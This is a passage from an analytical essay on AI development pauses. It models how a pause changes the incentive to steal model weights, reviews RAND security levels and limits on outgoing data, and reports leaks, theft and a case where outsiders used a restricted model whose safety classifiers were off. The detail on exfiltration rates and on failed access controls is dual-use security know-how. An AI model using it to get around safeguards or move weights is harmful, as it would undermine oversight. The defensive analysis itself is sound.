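### How much depends on the assumptions

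All these calculations assume that someone controls the launch date. In practice, several companies and states can each launch, and Binder points out that actors who care most about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. With the same rate of safety progress as before, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9% rather than 1%.

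In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. The country does better to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well not be worth it. So both racing and restraint can be stable, but the equations for a single decision-maker describe only restraint.

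Rivals also limit how long a pause can last. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is about the length of subphase 2a. A company pausing alone could therefore get the most productive few months of safety work but little more. Carlsmith calculates that even under a broad agreement, a non-participant with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years at recent rates of algorithmic progress.

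The main version of Bostrom's model also assumes that the decision-maker knows the launch risk. In another version, the risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut it by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. If AGI is five years away and safety progress is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. When testing lengthens the pause, existing dangerous models have more time to do harm, a hazard these tests don't measure.

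The most disputed assumption is that only people alive today count. In a footnote, Bostrom allows launch risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. A 20% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of one person in five, though for anyone who cares about future generations, extinction is far worse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to counting only people alive today and to measuring their interests mainly by their own well-being. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He fears policymakers will use the paper as a guide. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future people for later work.

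Counting future people makes both kinds of pause look better, because the loss from a year's delay falls from 0.75 or 2.5 points to about 0.1. It also shrinks the hazard from existing dangerous models, since only harm that threatens humanity's whole future then matters much. But it justifies longer pauses, which give the remaining hazard more time to add up.

Finally, the calculations assume that a successful launch would remove the background hazard. Carlsmith expects that the first years after safe superintelligence might still be quite dangerous. If a launch removed only half the hazard in the example, a year of waiting would lose 0.55 points to the hazard instead of 1.1, so the second year of the late pause would bring a net gain of 0.45 points instead of a net loss of 0.1. If a launch removed none of it, the hazard from existing models would be no reason to end a late pause, though it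 would still be a reason to have paused before those models existed.

Developers could also reduce the hazard without a superintelligence, by securing the weights and restricting who can use the models. If they cut it from 1 point a year to 0.4, the late pause in the example would remain at least as good as the early one for five years instead of two.

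## How a pause changes the reward for stealing weights

A pause would affect the hazard from existing dangerous models by changing what a thief gains from stealing one, how long the gain lasts and how well the owner can prevent the theft. Most published work on stolen weights assumes that AI development continues, so applying it to a pause takes some extrapolation.

### What a stolen model is worth

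The most obvious gain from stealing weights is avoiding the cost of training. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could respond to AI threats, quotes earlier security research saying that a thief could sometimes use the full model at a tiny fraction of that cost. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, says that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

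*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives reasons to think the gain from stealing weights is smaller. Ord considers a future in which developers stop scaling up training at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and spend 100 times as much on inference instead. Stealing weights then saves a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which had been falling by a factor of about 4 each year as algorithms and chips improved. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost much more than training the stolen model had if the thief ran it at the scale on which people use leading models.

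A training-only moratorium would create something like Ord's scenario by law. But his argument assumes that the thief could train a similar model instead, and a pause removes that option for anyone who obeys it. Anyone who disobeys has to hide a large training run from inspectors, whereas running a stolen model may take only a few chips. So during a pause, the value of stolen weights probably depends less on what training costs and more on what the thief can do with the model. Ord was writing about a technical plateau, so this conclusion about a legal pause is an extrapolation.

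### How long the value lasts

As an illustration, suppose a stolen model is worth V a month to the thief when it is new, after paying for chips and electricity. Without a pause, its value halves every 6 months as better models appear. (That matches Ord's factor of 4 a year, though he was describing training costs, not usefulness.) Over the model's whole life, the thief gains

V × 6/ln 2 ≈ 8.7V

Suppose a 24-month pause begins on the day of the theft and holds the weights' monthly value at V throughout. The thief gains 24V during the pause and 8.7V afterwards. The total of 32.7V is nearly four times as much as without a pause.

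The result depends on how quickly models would otherwise go out of date. The table repeats the calculation for the range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites for yearly algorithmic progress, on the rough assumption that a model loses value at the same rate.

| Yearly fall in value without a pause | Time to halve | Total without a pause | Total with a 24-month pause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 7.6 months | 10.9V | 34.9V | 3.2 |
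| Factor of 4 | 6 months | 8.7V | 32.7V | 3.8 |
| Factor of 60 | 2.0 months | 2.9V | 26.9V | 9.2 |

The faster AI was advancing before a pause, the more the pause multiplies the reward for stealing weights. If Amodei is right that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026, a pause now would raise the reward by a larger factor than the same pause would have a year ago.

Assuming a constant value probably overstates the thief's gain, because non-participants may build better models and developers may improve the ones they already have. If the value halved every 12 months during the pause, the total would be 15.1V, or 1.75 times the total without a pause.

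The calculation also counts only one theft. Without a pause, a thief can try to steal each new model, but each attempt takes preparation and may fail. During a pause, one successful theft keeps the thief at the frontier until the pause ends.

### A target that stands still

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, shows how continued development can give a thief a reason to wait. China's leaders want to steal the weights of the leading American company's model. They think their spies can probably do it only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. They can either take the current model or wait for a better one and risk security improving in the meantime. They wait, and steal the next model in February 2027.

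A pause would remove this dilemma, since there would be no better model to wait for. A thief who is ready does best to act at once, because each month of delay reduces the value of the theft by V. In the example, a theft 12 months into the pause is worth 20.7V instead of 32.7V. But a thief who is not ready can keep recruiting employees and studying the company's defences without worrying that the model will be out of date by the time they get in. *CloakLM* notes that models in service are already long-lived targets that stay unchanged across millions of requests. A pause would probably keep them unchanged for longer.

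The most dangerous time may be just before the pause begins. Spies would learn from the negotiations that a pause was likely, and would expect inspections and better security to follow. Barnett warns that even continuous surveillance of a developer might not be enough, because someone could have taken the weights before the surveillance started.

### What makes theft less attractive

A pause also gives defenders more time, much as Amodei expects a slowdown to do for alignment researchers. A developer that has stopped training can concentrate on protecting its existing models, without rebuilding its systems around a new one every few months. In the example, a pause makes a successful theft 3.8 times as valuable, so the chance of success would have to fall from, say, 20% to about 5% to leave the expected reward unchanged. A smaller fall could still reduce the number of thefts if the higher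 reward did not attract many more attempts. Two years of work might well be enough to stop a criminal gang, but stopping a capable state is much harder.

Developers may also need fewer copies of the weights during a pause. They no longer have to spread the weights across thousands of training chips, save new checkpoints or give a large research team access. However, using idle training chips for inference would add copies.

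Restricting chips could take away much of the reward for stealing weights. If a thief's monthly gain is proportional to the number of copies they can run, and chip monitoring keeps them to a fraction of the copies they would otherwise run, their monthly gain falls to the same fraction.

| Copies the thief can run | Total if monitoring continues after the pause | Total if monitoring ends with the pause |
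|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7V | 32.7V |
| Half | 16.3V | 20.7V |
| A quarter | 8.2V | 14.7V |
| A tenth | 3.3V | 11.1V |

If monitoring continues after the pause, limiting the thief to about a quarter of the copies cancels the pause's entire effect. If monitoring ends with the pause, no restriction can bring the total below 8.7V, because the thief can keep the weights until the chips are available again.

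Having fewer chips can also make a model's answers worse. By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold cut in inference reduces a model's ability about as much as a 25-fold cut in the computing power used to train it. Chip controls reduce the reward for theft even without a pause, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks coordination with China.

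These restrictions do much less against a thief who needs only a few copies. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* gives the group's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 10 million AI chips, the 150,000 they missed could still run 18,750 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy.

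An agreement can also penalize theft. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal from Barnett's institute, covers options from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure. To cancel the extra 24V in the example, the penalty would have to be 48V if the thief had a 50% chance of getting caught, and 240V, or 20 years of the stolen model's full value, if the chance was 10%.

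Barnett thinks governments worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also enforce the rules on others. But punishment may not work once the thief has the weights. In *AI 2027*, the US president responds to China's theft with cyberattacks on its AI project, but these do no serious immediate damage because China has already isolated and hardened its data centres.

Violators can be penalised only if they are caught, and a stolen model is easier to hide than a training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective ways of catching violations. Part of the reason, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, is that secret training across many sites would need tens of thousands of computing nodes, and technicians to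 visit them. Someone running a few copies of a stolen model needs hardly any staff, so fewer people could report it.

Inspections could help thieves. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections to collect intelligence. An inspector might learn where a data centre keeps its weights and who guards them, which is much of what a spy would want to know.

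### Rival states

A rival state probably has the most to gain from stealing weights. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that puts it permanently in second place. A pause that froze every country's models would keep it in second place until the pause ended. If China were six months behind at the start, as in *AI 2027*, stealing the leading model would close the gap for the whole of a 24-month pause. Without a pause, the United States would soon be ahead again.

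A state could also use the model for secret AI research. *AI 2027* estimates that the weights of an earlier and weaker American model would make Chinese research nearly 50% faster. At that rate, two years of secret work would achieve what would normally take about three, while countries that kept to the agreement made no progress. The state could gain this advantage without selling anything or letting outsiders see the model.

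A pause might also change what spies look for. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates how well companies protect their weights separately from how well they protect their algorithmic secrets, meaning their methods for building better models. These secrets are useful mainly to someone training a model, while anyone with enough chips can use the weights. In *AI 2027*, Russia steals American secrets but gets little from them because it has no major AI project of its own. A country in that position would have more use for a finished model, especially during a pause.

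Still, a higher reward may not lead to many more attempts by states. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have infiltrated the American company for years without a pause. A state that is already trying as hard as it can can't try much harder, and a state that benefits from an agreement could lose those benefits if its spies are caught. The higher reward probably matters more for countries that had not thought a theft worth the effort.

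*AI 2040* proposes making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. This would remove much of the motive for stealing weights, because a state that already has a frontier model has little reason to steal one. But each of those companies would hold weights that criminals might want, so the plan could also make theft easier for non-state actors.

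### Rival companies

A company that steals a model can match a competitor's product without paying to develop it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could take American models and transfer their abilities into their own models. They could then offer similar products at much lower prices, despite US limits on the chips they can buy.

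A pause would make stealing weights more tempting to a company that was behind, because it could no longer catch up by training a better model. But the company would have to sell what it stole, and a product that suddenly improved during a ban on training would attract inspectors and the victim's lawyers. A company in a country outside the pause could sell the stolen model more openly.

The profit may also be small. *CloakLM* refers to a "negligible marginal cost", but Ord points out that inference at scale is expensive. If running the model costs 80% of what customers pay for it, a 25% rise in the price of computing eliminates the profit.

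Better security alone may not discourage companies from stealing weights. An article in Just Security about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, argues that technical defences have not changed the incentives of Chinese laboratories. It calls for sanctions and trade restrictions on the companies responsible. The same argument could apply to stolen weights, although stealing weights is much harder than collecting outputs.

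### Criminal groups

How a pause affects a stolen model's value to criminals depends on what they want it for. Criminals who want it for hacking compete with defenders. If companies spend the pause using the same model to find and fix the flaws it can detect, a stolen copy becomes less useful for hacking, even though nobody has trained a better model.

A group that wants to build a biological weapon needs a model good enough for the task, and newer models elsewhere do not make that model less useful to it. Such a group would gain about as much from stealing one with or without a pause. The worked example therefore overstates the effect of a pause on the thieves who might do the most harm. If development continued, though, they might later be able to steal a more dangerous model.

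A stolen copy can also help criminals attack the original. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of research on model theft, lists this as one of thieves' motives, because full access to a copy lets them prepare attacks that would be harder to develop without that access. If a pause keeps the same model in service for years, those attacks may keep working for longer, unless the developer is allowed to retrain the safeguards.

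Chip monitoring would do little to stop a group that needs only one copy of the weights, and penalties aimed at governments would hardly worry it. A group with no use for the model could sell the weights to several buyers, and a rival state or company might pay more for them during a pause.

### Insiders

Employees may already have the access needed to steal weights. *AI 2027* describes a theft that relies on an employee's legitimate access, and it leaves open whether the employee is helping willingly, under threat or without knowing it.

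A pause could give more employees a motive to steal or leak weights. A developer might dismiss the people who ran its training, and they would still know where it keeps the weights and how it protects them. Other employees might own shares that had lost much of their value. Some might leak a model because they thought the pause was a mistake or believed rivals were cheating. These motives are guesses, since nobody has seen how staff behave during an AI pause.

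In *We’re Not Ready*, Karnofsky worried that if only some countries paused, many researchers would leave for the others. They would take their knowledge with them even if they left the weights behind. Barnett suggests that governments could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work, but this would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate. MIRI's proposal includes rewards and legal protection for researchers who report secret projects, which would give some insiders a reason to expose a theft instead of helping with it.

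The developer may also want a hidden copy, especially if the pause requires it to lock its models away or delete them. It might fear that a rival has kept one, or want to be ready when the pause ends. Barnett notes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could.

A training-only moratorium lets developers keep earning money from their models, so fewer people lose their jobs, but it leaves many copies in use. Locking the models away reduces the number of copies and of people with access, but probably leaves more employees with a grievance. Developers could retrain some of their former training staff to work on security, where their knowledge of the systems would be useful, but those staff would then keep their access to the weights.

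## Studies of how well model weights can be protected

A pause can make stolen weights several times more valuable, so its safety depends heavily on how well developers can protect them. Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024). The scale runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states.

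### Attackers and security levels

RAND groups attacks by the resources behind them into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). Each class has a matching security level.

| Attacker class | Typical operations | Matching level | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, or hackers attacking at random | SL1 | None specified |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | None specified |
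| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | SL4 | 4 |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | 8 |

An independent layer is one that the security team believes would hold even if attackers had broken all the others. RAND asks for more layers at higher security levels because capable states have a supply of software flaws that nobody else knows about. It also words its definition of the highest level more cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system only has to support a plausible claim that it would stop most OC5 operations.

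SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as encrypting the weights and keeping them on servers instead of laptops. Neither protects against a company's own staff. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and no more than 20 people can make a full copy. At SL4, the weights are kept in physically separate installations, and a security team of about 100 can veto product decisions.

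To reach SL5, a company would have to keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, or inside tamper-resistant hardware that does not exist yet. Armed guards would protect the site, nobody could work on the system alone, and staff would inspect every device about once a week. If the system broke down, engineers could not plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers lost service. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

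### How RAND made its estimates

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for real attacks that had used each one. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company at security level 1 (SL1). The team revised the scores after further comments and workshops. It put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method the defence blocks.

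The scores are rough summaries of opinion, and nobody has checked them against actual rates of theft. Experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement matters a great deal for a late pause. Developers could protect their existing models fairly soon if the first group is right, but if the second is right, the only sure protection against a determined state is not to have the weights, which favours pausing early.

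Each score also applies to a single operation. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent operations have a 65% chance of at least one success. A long pause gives attackers time for more attempts on the same model.

The scores are also limited to what attackers could do in 2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI tools now speed up the discovery of software flaws, and OpenAI rates its newest models Critical for cybersecurity. If such a model lets a criminal group do what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, the SL3 measures may no longer stop criminals. Defenders have the same models, so it is unclear which side has gained more.

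### Limits on outgoing data

Defenders have an advantage because weights are far larger than the answers a model produces. If a data centre can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who gets past every other defence still needs about 1,000 days to send out 1 terabyte. RAND recommends enforcing such limits in hardware at SL4, for example with low-capacity cables, which slow the theft even if nobody notices the intruder.

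Better compression methods shorten these times, so RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The last column of the table applies this adjustment to a 1-terabyte model.

| Limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if the effective size is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day (the example above) | 2.7 years | 100 days |
| 1% of the weights a year (an SL3 option for researchers who run their own code) | 100 years | 10 years |
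| 5% of the weights a year (SL4, across all network connections) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, everything leaving the isolated network) | 20 months | 2 months |

An SL5 organisation must also keep the SL4 limit on its network connections, and several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. These rules add protection beyond the SL5 limit, which looks surprisingly loose on its own.

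All of these limits restrict how fast data can leave, so they protect the weights less over a long pause. At 1 gigabyte a day, a thief could collect about 180 gigabytes in six months and 730 in two years. The model may still be at the frontier after a two-year pause.

A developer should therefore set the limit according to how long the pause may last. For example, if the effective size of the weights is 100 gigabytes and the developer wants at most a tenth of that to be able to leave during a two-year pause, the limit would be 10 gigabytes over 730 days, or about 14 megabytes a day.

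That is roughly 2.3 million words of plain text, which is plenty for a research team but would supply only about 2,300 customers of a public service with 1,000 words each per day. A service with 10 million such customers would send out about 60 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte every 17 days. A limit on total data can therefore protect a model that a few researchers use, but it does little for one with millions of customers. This may be partly why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

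Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, suggest ways to get more from a small allowance of outgoing data. A developer could process answers next to the model and send out only the part people need, without the long intermediate reasoning. They say limiting outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output people require. If small models became dangerous, developers would need other controls.

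### What developers have committed to

Anthropic has described in some detail the attackers it wants to stop. Its 2025 policy used a scale called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For models that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic promised to check whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, quotes a longer list of attackers that covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This list is close to RAND's OC3, so ASL-3 and SL3 have similar aims. But a company that judges itself to meet ASL-3 may not have all of RAND's SL3 measures.

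The same assessment gave Anthropic only 10% on whether its security commitments had measurable thresholds. It also quoted Anthropic's expectation that its models would need protection from state-level theft, especially if AI dramatically accelerated research. METR's estimate that AI had made development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast suggests that this acceleration may already be happening.

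Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This was in effect a conditional pause, triggered partly by poor security. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, with notes on the ASLs in an appendix. Anthropic is still working on security, which Amodei gave as one of the reasons for delaying the training of its next model.

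In confidential computing, a chip decrypts the model weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending this kind of protection to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. These statements describe what the companies want or plan, and do not show how secure their weights are today.

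### What outsiders say about current security

There is little outside evidence, and most of it is unfavourable. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met SL3 in July 2025. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less likely. A developer that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

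Bengio and colleagues found that security varies between developers and that some have made no public commitments about it. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not be able to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public. Skilled groups often stay inside a network undetected for years. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to hide the theft, especially during a pause, when running the model might violate an agreement.

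Testing can help, but it helps least against the strongest attackers. Companies can hire red teams, specialists who try to break in, to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial team can fully imitate OC5 attackers, so they want this done by government agencies, which have the necessary intelligence and hacking tools. They also call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies with good scores have fewer incidents.

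Experts can therefore show that a developer is insecure much more easily than that it is secure. One unprotected copy of the weights is enough to show insecurity, while a claim to have reached SL5 would rest largely on argument. This could cause trouble in a pause between rival states, because inspections thorough enough to settle the question could also help spies.

### How long SL5 would take

Gekker and colleagues estimate that, with private investment alone, AI companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three. They think SL5 would take until at least 2031, five years or more, and would need active support from national security agencies. Companies cannot run their own counterintelligence services and have little commercial reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits everyone else.

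The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is more optimistic. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on work that developers must start early, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

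The Task Force's date looks more like a target than a forecast, because its draft leaves several hard problems open. The Task Force does not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government powers, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state. Chips are another weak point, because some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks.

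Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and support across all four, to give the government and industry the option of SL5 if they come to need it. Government money and authority might make SL5 achievable sooner, though nobody has tried this.

These estimates are not fully independent of each other. Nevo was the first author of the RAND study and a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and three of Nevo's coauthors on the latter helped with the Task Force's draft. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendation for more testing. It is less clear how Irregular would gain from a longer estimate for SL5.

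### What a pause changes

A pause would remove some of the main obstacles to better security. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, each isolated installation that holds weights must be at a single site, and large transfers between sites must be made on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible, but that would not matter to a developer that has stopped training. It could gather its weights at one or two sites, take them offline and give far fewer people access to them. Being slowed down by security measures would also be less of a disadvantage if its rivals had stopped too.

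A pause also gives developers time to improve security, but perhaps not enough. By Gekker and colleagues' estimates, a developer starting from scratch could reach SL3 during a two-year pause and might just reach SL4, but would not reach SL5. The pause would therefore strengthen thieves' motive to steal weights before developers could protect them against top-priority state operations. Moving staff from training to security might speed up the work, but it would do little to shorten the time needed to design chips or construct secure buildings. A pause that also restricted new AI chips might even delay SL5, unless it exempted chips with better protection.

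These benefits are much smaller if the models stay in service. A popular model must run on many internet-connected machines and send out a lot of data. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 network has no systems open to the public. They designed it mainly for a company that uses its models for its own AI research, a use that a pause might well forbid. RAND expected that SL5 companies could still serve customers by using the tamper-resistant hardware, but Gekker and colleagues think a full version is probably several years away. Until then, a training-only moratorium would leave the most widely used models at SL4 or below.

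Developers could compromise by taking their most dangerous models offline and leaving weaker ones in service. This would protect the weights that matter most, but developers would lose some revenue, and customers could no longer do any good with those models. Someone would also have to decide which models are dangerous enough to withdraw.

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to build better models, which is the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A non-participant in the pause who learned it could train a dangerous model without stealing one.

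The five years needed to reach SL5 strengthen the case for doing this work before the first dangerous model exists. A late pause can provide the same five years, but thieves can spend that time trying to steal a dangerous model that already exists.

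## Case reports of leaks, theft and copying

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, and this still seems to be true in December 2026. It is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. If only one theft in ten became public, a single theft would have a 90% chance of staying secret, and five thefts would have a 59% chance of all staying secret. Most of the cases below became known because someone published the stolen files or an outsider noticed something.

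### Leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a link to the full set of weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies but went on giving approved researchers access. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company to ask how the leak had happened. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

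People outside Meta quickly adapted LLaMA. By mid-March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran it on a laptop. Stanford researchers had also turned the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600, by training it on 52,000 examples they generated with an OpenAI model.

There is little sign that the LLaMA leak led to serious harm, but the model was weaker than chatbots already open to the public, so this is almost no evidence of what would happen if a dangerous model leaked. The speed of the leak is more informative, since Meta lost control of the weights about a week after announcing them. Its removal requests did not get that control back.

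A leaked frontier model would be harder for hobbyists to run than LLaMA. If each weight is rounded to four bits, the largest LLaMA needs about 33 gigabytes of memory, which some laptops have. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes at the same precision. Almost no home computer has that much, but a company or criminal group could rent a single server that does.

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and testers noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's private models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said the files were a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on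 Llama 2. He did not demand that the files be removed, and jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

The harm was again small because the model was not dangerous. In both cases, however, the developer had deliberately given the weights to a limited group of outsiders, the arrangement that Barnett thought authorities could hardly verify. A watermark may help a developer identify who leaked a model, but it cannot undo the leak. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous model safe through a pause would do well not to give the weights to customers at all.

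### The theft of Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account from May 2022 until the spring of 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training and running AI models. During the same period he discussed a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another, without telling Google.

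Google discovered the copying late and partly by luck. In December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded some other files, and he signed a statement about deleting any confidential material he still had. At the end of the month Google learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing, and only then searched the records of his network activity and found the earlier copying. The US government charged him in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in 2025. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

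Ding took no weights, so his case is not an exception to the record, but it is more useful as evidence about insiders. His uploads were discovered about 19 months after they began, and the verdict came about 44 months after they began. Someone who did the same at the start of a two-year pause might not receive a verdict until more than a year and a half after the pause ended. The threat of prosecution may still deter people, but a court is unlikely to act in time to stop the material from being used.

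Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped him either, because a few thousand pages contain far less data than a model. During a pause, such material would mainly help non-participants, since it is useful for building and running large clusters.

### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

Several incidents in 2026 involved access to a model or its developer's systems, but no known theft of weights. In April, Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected companies because of its hacking abilities. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that one member of the group was an Anthropic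 contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating.

Anthropic has since confirmed what is probably the same case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details from Anthropic's August risk report. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose staff write and rate training examples, had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to a version of Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had taken weights. The month, the vendor connection and the length of access all match Bloomberg's story. Anthropic's account therefore confirms that outsiders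 used a restricted model, but the claim that they began on the first day still depends on Bloomberg's source.

This case may be the closest thing so far to a trial of a late pause with controls on use, where only approved customers can use a dangerous model. The controls failed for two weeks, and Anthropic found out only through a tip. Still, a developer that discovers unauthorised use can cut it off, which it can't do once an outsider has the weights.

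The same report disclosed a larger gap, in which the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what would have been blocked. Anthropic later used another model to search the old conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse.

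That is fairly reassuring about what happened, but less so about the controls. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

In October 2026, researchers at the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The weakness was in third-party software, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It said that its monitoring had already detected some of the activity and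 that source code and weights were untouched.

Developers guard weights more heavily than meeting notes, and nothing public suggests that the researchers tried to reach the weights, so it would be wrong to infer either that thieves could take the weights in 12 hours or that the weights are secure. Anthropic thinks that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the August risk report.

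### Distillation by Chinese companies

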